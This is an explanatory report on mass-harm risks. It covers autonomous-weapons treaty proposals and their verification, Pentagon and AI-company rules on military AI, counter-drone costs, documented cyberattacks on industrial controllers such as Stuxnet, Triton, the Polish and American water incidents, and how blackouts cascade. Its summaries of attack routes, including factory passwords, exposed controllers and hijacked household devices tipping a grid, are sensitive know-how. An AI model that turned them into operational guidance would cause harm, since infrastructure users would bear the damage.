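Most treaty proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban those whose effects the user cannot foresee or control and those that target people. Armies could keep the others under limits. Stop Killer Robots wants much the same, with a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Julien Thöni, the president of the Review Conference, also expects the next two years of talks to separate weapons that states can prohibit from those they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

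The ICRC would let the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military "by nature". Tanks qualify, but buses and bridges do not, because they become lawful targets only through how they are used. The rule would therefore keep buses out of a weapon's target profile, which addresses the ICRC's own example of a bus that temporarily carries soldiers. Other common proposals would limit a weapon's search area, search time and number of attacks.

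Under such a treaty, a ship could still use guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A drone that searches a battlefield for tanks would be legal within limits. The treaty would ban the weapons in *Slaughterbots*, and those in the disputed "Terminator" test if they attacked soldiers directly.

Distinguishing autonomous weapons that attack people from those that attack military objects is sensible for preventing mass harm. Weapons that attack tanks also kill the crews, but the number of enemy tanks limits the deaths, while weapons that attack people have no comparable limit. But a drone that attacks trucks can have the same camera, processor, motors and explosive as one that attacks people.

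### Why compliance is hard to check

Arms control works best with things that inspectors can count. The United States and the Soviet Union could see each other's missile silos by satellite, and a silo takes months to build. With a drone, a single setting may determine whether it is legal, such as whether it waits for a person's confirmation or whether "person" is on its list of targets. An army could change that setting minutes after the inspectors left. The army would also be reluctant to let inspectors read the software, because anyone who knows how a weapon recognises its targets can work out how to fool it.

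Records could help after an attack. The control station could store who approved each strike and what they saw, along with a digital fingerprint of the record. This is a short code calculated from the record, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the record. If the army gave each fingerprint to an outside body when the record was made, it could later open a disputed record and prove that it had not been altered. But the army could also fail to record its illegal attacks, and a drone that had lost its link might have nothing to record. The traceability requirement that the expert group deleted in September would have been a first step towards such a system.

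Inspectors could also look for arsenals that would be impractical without autonomy. If an army had a million small anti-personnel drones but only a thousand pilots, inspectors would have reason to suspect that it planned to use them autonomously. This test has become less useful since 2022, because an army at war may now have millions of drones without planning to use them autonomously, and better software lets each pilot handle more of them.

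Captured weapons, such as the V2U that Ukrainian forces intercepted, offer better evidence. Their software and components can show what a drone could do, though not always which mode it was in when it attacked. Enforcing a ban would therefore depend heavily on captured weapons, intelligence and informants, which would expose a large programme much more easily than a few modified drones.

### The record of the chemical weapons ban

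A treaty seems unlikely to deter someone who intends to kill thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now includes nearly every state, is a fair test of this objection.

Syria's record with chemical weapons supports the objection. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. Under threat of American strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it hid part of its programme. In 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, killing more than 80 people.

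Elsewhere the chemical weapons ban achieved a great deal. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Destroyed weapons cannot be sold, stolen or given to an ally. Governments also control the sale of ingredients, which makes it harder for small groups to produce their own. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, yet its home-made sarin killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The convention had not yet taken effect, so the low death toll was not due to the treaty, but the attack shows how much harder mass killing can be without military supplies.

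Comparing a ban on autonomous weapons with the ban on chemical weapons makes it look more workable than it is. Chemical weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and suits, so most armies gave up little, whereas drones are among the most useful weapons in Ukraine. Sarin also leaves traces in soil and blood, but a software decision to attack leaves no similar trace in the victim.

A treaty could still make it harder for a small group to kill on a large scale. Such a group would need hundreds of thousands of weapons and would probably have to buy or steal them. If no government mass-produced autonomous weapons that target people, there would be far fewer to buy or steal. A treaty would do much less to stop a government with its own factories from attacking its own population.

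### National and company rules

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often think it does. The directive bans no type of weapon outright, but senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

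IANS reports that President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in June 2026 and that the Pentagon had not released one by late September. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated, not replaced. The Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress, so it is a much weaker commitment than a law or a treaty.

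The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, and an audit suggests that its staff follow them unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, questioned officials on 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, too few to do much for 300 projects. The audit's sample was small, however, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

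Companies can set their own limits, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to do. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were too unreliable for such weapons, though he did not oppose the weapons in principle. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, arguing that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

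Anthropic refused. At the end of February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law, which kept the company out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued.

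OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The published terms bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the terms fix those rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser directive would not weaken them. But the Pentagon policy in force at signing was the 2023 directive, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

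AI companies' rules probably matter less for drones than for planning. The program that recognises a truck in drone footage is small, and an army can get one without help from the makers of large language models. Military planners have more use for the large models. The Washington Post reported, according to IANS, that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. A limit on fully autonomous weapons doesn't prevent this use as long as people order the strikes.

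### Stopping the drones

Armies that cannot rely on laws to prevent attacks have to stop the weapons in the air. Jamming has been the cheapest way to do this because one transmitter can disrupt many drones without using ammunition. But an autonomous weapon doesn't need a link to a pilot, and one that navigates by camera doesn't need satellite signals either.

Autonomy also makes drones harder to find. Many detectors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. If a drone transmits nothing, defenders have to find it with radar, cameras or microphones, usually at shorter range, and a small drone looks much like a bird on radar. Defenders therefore get less warning, and they also lose their cheapest weapon, which is jamming the radio link.

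The remaining defences work whether a person or software is steering the drone. Nets cannot cover a whole city. Guns are cheap to fire, but most reach only a kilometre or two, so a country needs a great many of them. Interceptor drones chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. Missiles have the longest range but cost the most.

The usual way to compare these defences is to set the cost of destroying a drone against the cost of the drone. The prices below are rounded from public figures for 2025 and early 2026. The table assumes two shots per drone destroyed, an invented figure that is too low for some of the defences. The long-range drone is an Iranian-designed Shahed, at about $35,000, and the small one is a short-range attack drone, at $500.

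| Defence | One shot | Cost per drone destroyed | Against a $35,000 drone | Against a $500 drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $8 million | about 230 times its price | 16,000 times |
| Laser-guided rocket | $30,000 | $60,000 | 1.7 times | 120 times |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | $6,000 | about one-sixth | 12 times |

Interceptor drones have made it cheaper to shoot down a Shahed than to launch one, which helps explain why Ukraine has put so much effort into them. But every defence in the table still costs more than the attack when used against small drones, which matter most for the scalability argument.

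Firing $8 million of missiles at a $35,000 drone is sensible if the drone would otherwise hit a full apartment block, but the missiles run out. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in all of 2025, and Russia launched about 810 drones at Ukraine in a single night that September. Buying quickly also matters, because both sides change their drones within weeks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to speed up the Pentagon's slow approval of weapons that destroy drones.

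The main difficulty in defending a city against a surprise drone attack is responding in time. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres in two minutes. In that time, the defenders would have to notice the attack and launch thousands of interceptors from whichever neighbourhood the attackers chose. Money is a smaller obstacle. Stopping 10,000 small weapons with two interceptors each would take 20,000 interceptors, or $60 million. A government could buy that many for each of a hundred cities for $6 billion, well under 1 percent of American military spending.

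Weapons that hit many drones at once might do better. High-power microwaves can overload the electronics of every drone in the beam, and the American company Epirus says its system brought down 49 together in a demonstration in August 2025. But the range is short, and shielding can protect some electronics.

A person could not approve each shot at thousands of drones in two minutes, so any defence would itself have to be an autonomous weapon. The proposed treaties would allow it because it attacks objects and not people. It would also face the same problem as the Patriot batteries in 2003, but in a harder setting, because police helicopters, air ambulances and delivery drones fly over cities, and on nearly every day of the year there would be no attackers among them.

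## How a computer intrusion damages physical equipment

An intruder who wants to damage a pump or a turbine usually starts several computers away from it. They have to reach the controller that runs the machine, learn enough about the machine to harm it, and get past protections that engineers installed against ordinary breakdowns. Many intruders have reached a controller, but very few have damaged the machine it runs.

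### The layers of a plant

A typical plant has an office network and a separate control network for running the process. A firewall between them should let through only the traffic the plant needs. The control network holds the supervisory system and the workstations on which engineers program the controllers, called PLCs. The PLCs sit below the control network, and The Bond Buyer describes them as essentially the final layer before the physical equipment, meaning the pumps, valves and motors.

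Hazardous plants also have an independent safety system with its own sensors and controllers. It acts only when the pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit, and then it shuts the process down whatever the ordinary controllers are doing. Many machines have mechanical protection as well, such as a relief valve, which has no computer to attack and is held shut by a spring until the pressure gets too high.

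Suppose a boiler normally runs at 10 bar and an intruder changes its controller's target to 20 (the numbers are invented). When the pressure reaches 12 bar, the safety system cuts off the fuel. If the cutoff failed, the relief valve would open at 13. The boiler and the people beside it are unharmed, but everyone who depends on it for heat loses their supply. Safety systems prevent accidents by shutting equipment down, so they offer little protection against an attacker who only wants to stop the service.

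Small sites often lack most of these layers. A rural pumping station may have one controller and a modem. If anyone on the internet can reach that modem, an intruder doesn't have to go through an office network.

### The stages of an intrusion

In most of the serious cases described in public reports, the intruder gets into a connected computer, moves from there towards the control network, studies what the equipment does, and then attacks it. Many intruders also damage computers before leaving, which slows repairs and destroys evidence.

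*Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the whole sequence of an attack on a Polish plant that generates electricity and supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, published the report in August 2026 after an investigation of more than three months.

The intruder first broke into a wind farm, which communicated with the regional grid operator over a private mobile data network. A controller at the heating plant used the same network. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other, and the plant's controller still had its factory password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took this route. Once inside, the intruder spent about a week studying the plant's control system.

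On 29 December the intruder was active in the plant's network from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. They stopped several controllers and locked the staff out of them, and a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30, while the intruder was still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

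The plant's managers first blamed a contractor, because maintenance was under way that morning. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about others on the same day. Some unexplained faults elsewhere may well have been attacks too, so published counts of attacks are probably too low.

An intruder can also cause a plant to shut down without tampering with its controllers. The blogger Hammer, citing US government documents, describes a 2020 case in which ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) spread to a gas pipeline operator's control network and disabled the screens its staff used to monitor the pipeline. The controllers kept working, but the company shut the pipeline for about two days because its staff could no longer see what was happening in it. Colonial Pipeline also shut down its own pipeline in 2021, after ransomware hit its business systems.

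### What attackers have broken so far

| Attack | What the attackers reached | What broke or stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Centrifuge controllers | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months | Iran replaced the centrifuges |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Control rooms of three power companies | Power to about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
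| Ukraine, 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour | Staff restored power by hand |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A plant's safety controllers | Production, twice | Two emergency shutdowns | Investigators found the malware |
| Poland, 2025 (smaller heating plant) | Process controllers | A turbine and a water treatment system | A short outage | Staff reloaded backups |
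| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, 2023 | The controller of a water booster station | Automatic control | Not published | Staff ran the station by hand |
| Muleshoe, Texas, 2024 | A water utility's control screen | A tank overflowed | 30 to 45 minutes | Staff switched to manual control |
| Braham, Minnesota, 2026 | A water plant's control system | The treatment plant | About two hours | Staff restarted the plant |

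None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, so none reaches the lowest rung of the ladder, which is hundreds of deaths. Stuxnet is the only attack in the table that clearly destroyed machinery on a large scale. The others mostly stopped equipment that staff could restart.

Stuxnet was a program that spread to Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on portable drives, since the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made it, though neither has confirmed this. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges until many failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that about 1,000 failed, based on inspectors' counts of the centrifuges that Iran removed. Stuxnet's makers reportedly had centrifuges of the same type to practise on, which very few attackers could arrange.

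In Ukraine in 2015, intruders took over operators' workstations and used them to open circuit breakers. American government investigators estimated that about 225,000 customers lost power. The outage ended within hours, but the intruders had also disabled communication equipment at the substations, and the control centres were still not fully working two months later, which would have made an electricity shortage harder to manage.

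In the 2016 attack, malware sent the commands to the breakers itself, so no one had to operate a workstation. Dragos, an American industrial security company, later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power would cause lasting damage, but that attempt failed. Hammer calls the two attacks the only confirmed cases in which a cyberattack cut power, but this omits an October 2022 attack in which, according to the security company Mandiant, Russian intruders tripped breakers at a Ukrainian substation during a wave of missile strikes.

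The Triton attack is the most worrying case for human life. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the controllers of its independent safety system. In an indictment published in 2022, US prosecutors accused an employee of a Russian defence research institute of helping to install software that would have let the attackers stop the system from working properly. Instead the software caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down in June and again in August. Nobody outside the group knows what it planned to do next. If the software had worked, the plant would have been running without protection, and an ordinary breakdown could have killed workers.

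CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how the Polish attack of December 2025 reached 30 or more wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, as well as the smaller heating plant. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the equipment that the grid operator used to monitor and control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers could have interrupted generation too, but that losing all the farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

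At the large heating plant, intruders had been in the network on and off since March, though CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people throughout. They tried to erase data on the company's office computers and servers, but security software blocked them. The attack came during snowstorms and low temperatures, and the software may have kept many people from losing heat, though CERT Polska does not claim that a successful attack would have cut it off.

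Poland's computer emergency team attributed the attack to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different Russian group.

### The American water attacks

The attacks on American water systems took much less skill. In November 2023 a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller near Aliquippa and put a political message on its screen. Hammer cites an official count of at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make across the country, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. Two months later, a group with links to Russia caused the overflow in Muleshoe after guessing the password of a control screen that a vendor ran.

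In April 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) and other agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting equipment at some water systems. At the end of July, intruders hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota within about two days. Minnesota's IT agency told The Hacker News (2026) that the effects varied and that it was still determining how many systems had been disrupted, so the count includes every system affected in any way, whether or not a plant or pump stopped.

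Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, temporarily lost the use of its water treatment plant. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. In Straight Arrow's *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota’s water*, the mayor says the town restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. In both accounts, residents had stored water to use in the meantime. At 300 litres per person per day, the town would have used about 43 cubic metres in two hours, and a small town's water tower typically holds several times that.

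The effects were worse in some places. The FBI and EPA alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can be a health risk because untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes. McLaughlin mentions a short boil-water notice in Clayton County, Georgia, after a pump station failed.

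American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iran was probably responsible, but investigators described this assessment as preliminary. President Trump rejected it and blamed Minnesota officials. By mid-August the government had not formally accused anyone.

### How often attacks have physical effects

The most widely cited count, in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026), is 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The security company Waterfall produced the report with ICS STRIVE, a database of industrial incidents. Waterfall sells equipment that protects industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. But the report leads with the decline and lists every incident it counted. Peterson (2026), a commentator on industrial security, praises it for both, and considers the number very small and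 largely unchanged since 2022.

The count covers much more than attacks on controllers. An incident qualifies if it delayed production, even when the intruder affected only office computers. Most cases since 2019 have been ransomware, and the costliest case of 2025 closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month. The list also includes the grounding of a container ship in the Red Sea because of interference with its satellite positioning. Only 7 of the 57 attacks hit oil and gas, water, electricity or metals and mining.

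In earlier years, attackers compromised the control equipment itself in roughly 30 percent of the cases Waterfall counted. The same share in 2025 would mean about 17 attacks worldwide. Waterfall no longer publishes this breakdown, because 65 percent of the public reports on that year's incidents did not explain how the attack stopped production.

The total is also certainly too low, as Ginter and colleagues point out, because many victims don't disclose attacks. They left out the Polish attack as a "near miss" because the power stayed on. CERT Polska had not yet revealed that a turbine had stopped at the smaller heating plant, which would probably have qualified the attack for inclusion.

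Attacks by states and politically motivated hackers doubled to 14 in 2025. This increase matters more for mass harm than the overall decline, because these attackers often want to disrupt service, while criminals mostly want money. But the count is small enough that one month of heavy attacks during a war could double it again.

### Why intruders rarely do more damage

An intruder who can send commands to a controller still has to know which commands would break something, and engineers spend years learning how a particular process behaves. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* makes this argument using the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Kaspersky's researchers called many modern attempted attacks on industrial equipment "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

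In one attack covered by the review, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed the refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded its compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system, partly because the new compressors did not match the old ones. The attacker must have known something about refrigeration, because they could not have learned from the software that liquid ruins a compressor.

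The security company Darktrace found that ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deletes itself because of an error in the code that checks whether it has reached the right target. Its developers apparently wanted it to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but the code meant to do this only adds text to a file, and the code for communicating with industrial equipment is incomplete. The code that copies the malware to other computers does work.

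Darktrace thought that a working version of ZionSiphon could have done real damage. The same could be said of almost any attack plan, and ZionSiphon's developers had not written the hardest part. The targeting error was an ordinary programming mistake, which better knowledge of water treatment would not have prevented. Help Net Security therefore goes too far when it calls such knowledge the whole difference between ZionSiphon and the attack on the food plant. The developers also seem to have been poor programmers, or to have released ZionSiphon before it was finished.

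Restraint also helps explain the lack of damage. Ransomware gangs want money, and an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* argues that hurting people is bad for their business. Governments may hold back for fear of retaliation. Ginter and colleagues add that states use the cheapest tool that will do the job and are almost certainly capable of more than they have shown. The record so far is therefore good evidence about hacktivists and criminals, who have often tried and failed, but much weaker evidence about what a large state could do in a war.

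The knowledge gap may also be narrowing. Dragos reports that several groups now study how plants control their processes and copy the files that describe them, which it says removes "the last practical barrier" to causing physical harm. Dragos sells protection against such groups, and the phrase is too strong, because even an attacker who understands a process perfectly still has to deal with the safety system and the staff. AI models might supply some of the missing knowledge. The Polish intruder had a week to study the heating plant but did little more than switch controllers off, which requires no understanding of turbines.

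Safety systems and the physical limits of the equipment restrict the damage that even attackers who understand the process can do. A dosing pump that can deliver at most three times the normal amount of chlorine cannot deliver a hundred times as much, whatever command it receives. Chris Hughes, who runs the water system in Cavendish, Vermont, with one colleague, told McLaughlin that poisoning the water remotely might be difficult. He was more worried that an intruder could burst a pipe by making the pressure rise and fall. Designers may not have included a safety system to prevent this, since repeated, deliberate pressure changes would not come from an ordinary fault.

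Staff who can run the plant by hand are the other main protection, and they ended most of the attacks in the table. But the number of staff limits how quickly they can restart many sites. Suppose a utility has 60 pumping stations and four crews, and each crew needs an hour to drive to a station and start it by hand. Restarting all 60 takes 15 hours. If the water towers hold enough for 12 hours, the last 12 stations will restart after their districts have run dry. If an attack stopped only one station, a crew could restart it in an hour with little disruption.

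Some plants have lost the ability to go back to manual work. In 2025 attackers twice disabled the Russian system that tracks animal products. According to Ginter and colleagues, some meat plants switched to printed certificates and carried on, while others were so automated that they had to stop for days.

Manual operation also helps only if someone can repair the computers in the meantime. Ginter and colleagues warn that an attack could permanently disable most of a plant's controllers of one model. Plants keep only a few spares for normal wear, and replacements for old equipment may no longer be sold, so engineers would have to install and test a new system while the plant stood idle for weeks or months. No publicly known outage has lasted that long for this reason. Disabling controllers this way is probably the most realistic way for a fairly unskilled attacker to cause a long outage,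 because it requires much less knowledge than wrecking a turbine.

### What networks give attackers and defenders

Hammer writes that remote access lets a crew of two run a plant that used to need six. Running the plant by hand is one of the main defences after an attack, and the same connection that lets an intruder in leaves the utility with only two people to do it.

When sites share a supplier, an attacker who breaks into one can use the same method on others. The FBI and EPA found that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims of the July attacks, which could let an attacker who got into one get into others. In Poland, CERT Polska found that the configuration error in the private mobile network was common, and believes it is also widespread abroad. Companies in the industry also often reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites. A small utility can't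 easily discover these weaknesses, because it hired the contractor so that it wouldn't have to understand the network itself.

Identical devices share the same weaknesses, as do autonomous weapons that run identical software. But the harm from an intrusion can vary because identical controllers do different jobs. The FBI and EPA report that the harm in July depended on what each controller did, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

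This makes it much easier to break into many plants than to physically damage them. An attacker who has learned to disable one model of controller might do it at a thousand utilities with a program that runs overnight. To damage equipment at a thousand different plants, the attacker would have to understand each one. At a week per plant, roughly the time the Polish intruder spent, that would take one person 19 years. Unless attackers find a much faster way to study plants, widespread attacks will tend to go no further than disabling controllers, and attacks that damage equipment will tend to hit only one or a few plants.

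Networks help defenders too. The security software at the large Polish heating plant could detect an attack in progress because it monitored computers across the whole company. CERT Polska used the mobile network operator's records to trace the attacker's route, even though the attacker had wrecked the device at the centre of it. In July, the American water industry's information-sharing body quickly held a call to tell its roughly 400 members what the government knew, but most of the country's more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems were not on it.

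Many of the weaknesses that attackers have used so far are easy to fix. The July attackers targeted controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, some of which still had their factory passwords. The official advice is to take controllers off the open internet, change the passwords, keep tested backups and practise running the plant by hand. Replacing the controllers is harder, and fixing their software can be too. Mike Searight, who used to manage computer systems for the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that a manufacturer has to certify each software fix, that installing it may mean stopping the plant, and that sometimes no fix exists.

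Progress has been slow even on the cheap measures. Hammer cites a May 2024 EPA finding that over 70 percent of the water systems inspected since September 2023 were violating basic security requirements. The Aliquippa attack had shown the danger of leaving factory passwords in place in November 2023, but attackers were still finding such passwords in July 2026.

These measures would do less against an intruder who is already inside and waiting. American agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese state group they call Volt Typhoon had been in some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for disruption in a crisis. Such a group has had far longer than a week to study the equipment. It could also attack when the crews who would restart the pumps by hand are already busy, such as during a cold spell or on the first day of a war.

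## How a blackout spreads and how many people it kills

An attacker who disconnects a few power stations can black out far more people than those stations supply. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after losing generation equal to about 8 percent of demand. The Spanish government found no sign of a cyberattack. The speed of the rest of the grid's response largely determines how far a failure spreads, but the number of deaths depends much more on how long the power stays off.

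### Why supply and demand have to match

Grids store very little electricity, so at every moment power stations have to generate about as much as customers use. Much of the power comes from heavy generators that spin in step with one another. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 in North America.

When a power station fails, customers carry on using as much electricity as before. The missing energy comes out of the generators that are still spinning, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If a large customer disconnects, they speed up and it rises. Operators can therefore detect a mismatch just by measuring the frequency. The textbook relation is:

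rate of change = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

The inertia constant is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the grid's full output. The 2 appears because this energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a machine that slows by 1 percent loses about 2 percent of its energy.

Suppose a fault at a power station removes 2 gigawatts (GW) from a 100 GW grid that runs at 50 Hz and has an inertia constant of 4 seconds:

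2 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.125 Hz per second

With no response, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in eight seconds, and at that level grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically. If reserves replaced the lost power at a steady rate over ten seconds, the frequency would stop falling at about 49.4 Hz and hardly anyone would notice.

On a grid a tenth of the size, the same loss would make the frequency fall by 1.25 Hz per second. It would pass 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds, before the reserves had done much. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, assumes in its planning studies that a total blackout could follow if the frequency leaves the range from 47.5 to 51.5 Hz. The small grid would fall to 47.5 Hz in two seconds. ENTSO-E also notes that such swings are rare on large grids unless the grid splits into separate parts.

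Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries add nothing to the inertia constant in *Inertia* (2018), a paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. A grid that relies on them therefore has less time to react, although batteries partly make up for this because they can respond in a fraction of a second.

### Reserves, load shedding and relays

Some power stations run below full output so that their controls can raise it automatically within seconds when the grid's frequency drops. This gives operators some minutes to start other stations.

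If the reserves are too small or too slow, automatic load shedding disconnects whole districts in stages until demand matches the remaining supply. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) describes an August 2019 incident that left more than a million British customers without power for nearly an hour. Load shedding disconnected them, and the rest of the country kept its power, as intended.

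A protective relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point in the grid and disconnects a line or machine if the reading passes a limit. This prevents damage that could take months to repair. But each generator that is disconnected leaves the remaining ones with a larger shortfall, and their relays may then disconnect them too. A cascading failure can therefore spread through a grid without damaging any equipment.

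Cascading failures often stop partway. For example, on 8 January 2021 the continental European grid split in two for an hour, and ENTSO-E (2021) found no major effect on customers' supply.

### The Iberian blackout

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, concludes that the blackout of 28 April 2025 spread through rising voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe.

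Long power lines push the voltage up when they carry little power. Operators bring it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, meaning energy that flows back and forth on the grid without doing any work. Many generators can also absorb reactive power. When one of those disconnects, the grid loses the generator's output and some of its own ability to hold the voltage down.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but this also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the rest of the sequence:

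- 12:32:00 to 12:32:57: small wind and solar plants reduce their output or disconnect, which removes 208 megawatts (MW). Demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnect.
- 12:32:57: a transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it.
- 12:33:16: solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW.
- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW.
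- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:24: the last link to France disconnects and the system collapses.

The losses up to 12:33:18 totaled a little over 2.5 GW. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) puts unmet demand at 25.6 GW in Spain and 5.9 GW in Portugal, so the cascade multiplied the original loss about twelvefold.

The panel found several causes. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they generated less, even if the voltage was rising. Several large conventional plants often absorbed less than the operator had asked for. Spain also had reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was on, and staff didn't have time to connect the rest.

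Spain's voltage limits left little margin before generators could disconnect. The country let its 400-kilovolt lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, but some generators only had to stay connected up to 435. Relays at some plants were also set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400-kilovolt grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems, which cites the panel's earlier factual report. That is within even the stricter European limit.

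Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when frequency falls, because it is designed for a grid that is short of power. Disconnecting them corrects a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, denied that low inertia caused the blackout and said the grid had more inertia that day than ENTSO-E recommends. The company had an interest in blaming the power plants, but the panel's simulations support its denial. In them, Spain and Portugal lost synchronization with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW, so anyone considering only the balance of power would have expected the grid to survive.

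Some of the sequence is still uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes that, according to the panel, some plant owners had no fault records to hand over and some clocks were too inaccurate to establish which plant disconnected first. The general mechanism still seems well supported, since the simulations show that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But after an attack, missing records and inaccurate clocks would make it hard to tell sabotage from a badly set relay.

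An attacker could in principle wait for such a weak moment and would then have to disconnect very little. But the moment would be hard to recognise. Spain's own operators had far better data than an intruder is likely to have, and they did not foresee this one.

### Hijacked household devices

An attacker might also unbalance a grid without breaking into a power company's network. Many air conditioners, heaters and car chargers now connect to the internet, and someone who controlled enough of them could switch them all on at once.

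In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated five variants of this attack on models of real grids and found that it could cause local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. In their most striking result, a 1 percent rise in demand on a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak started a cascade that cut off 86 percent of the load.

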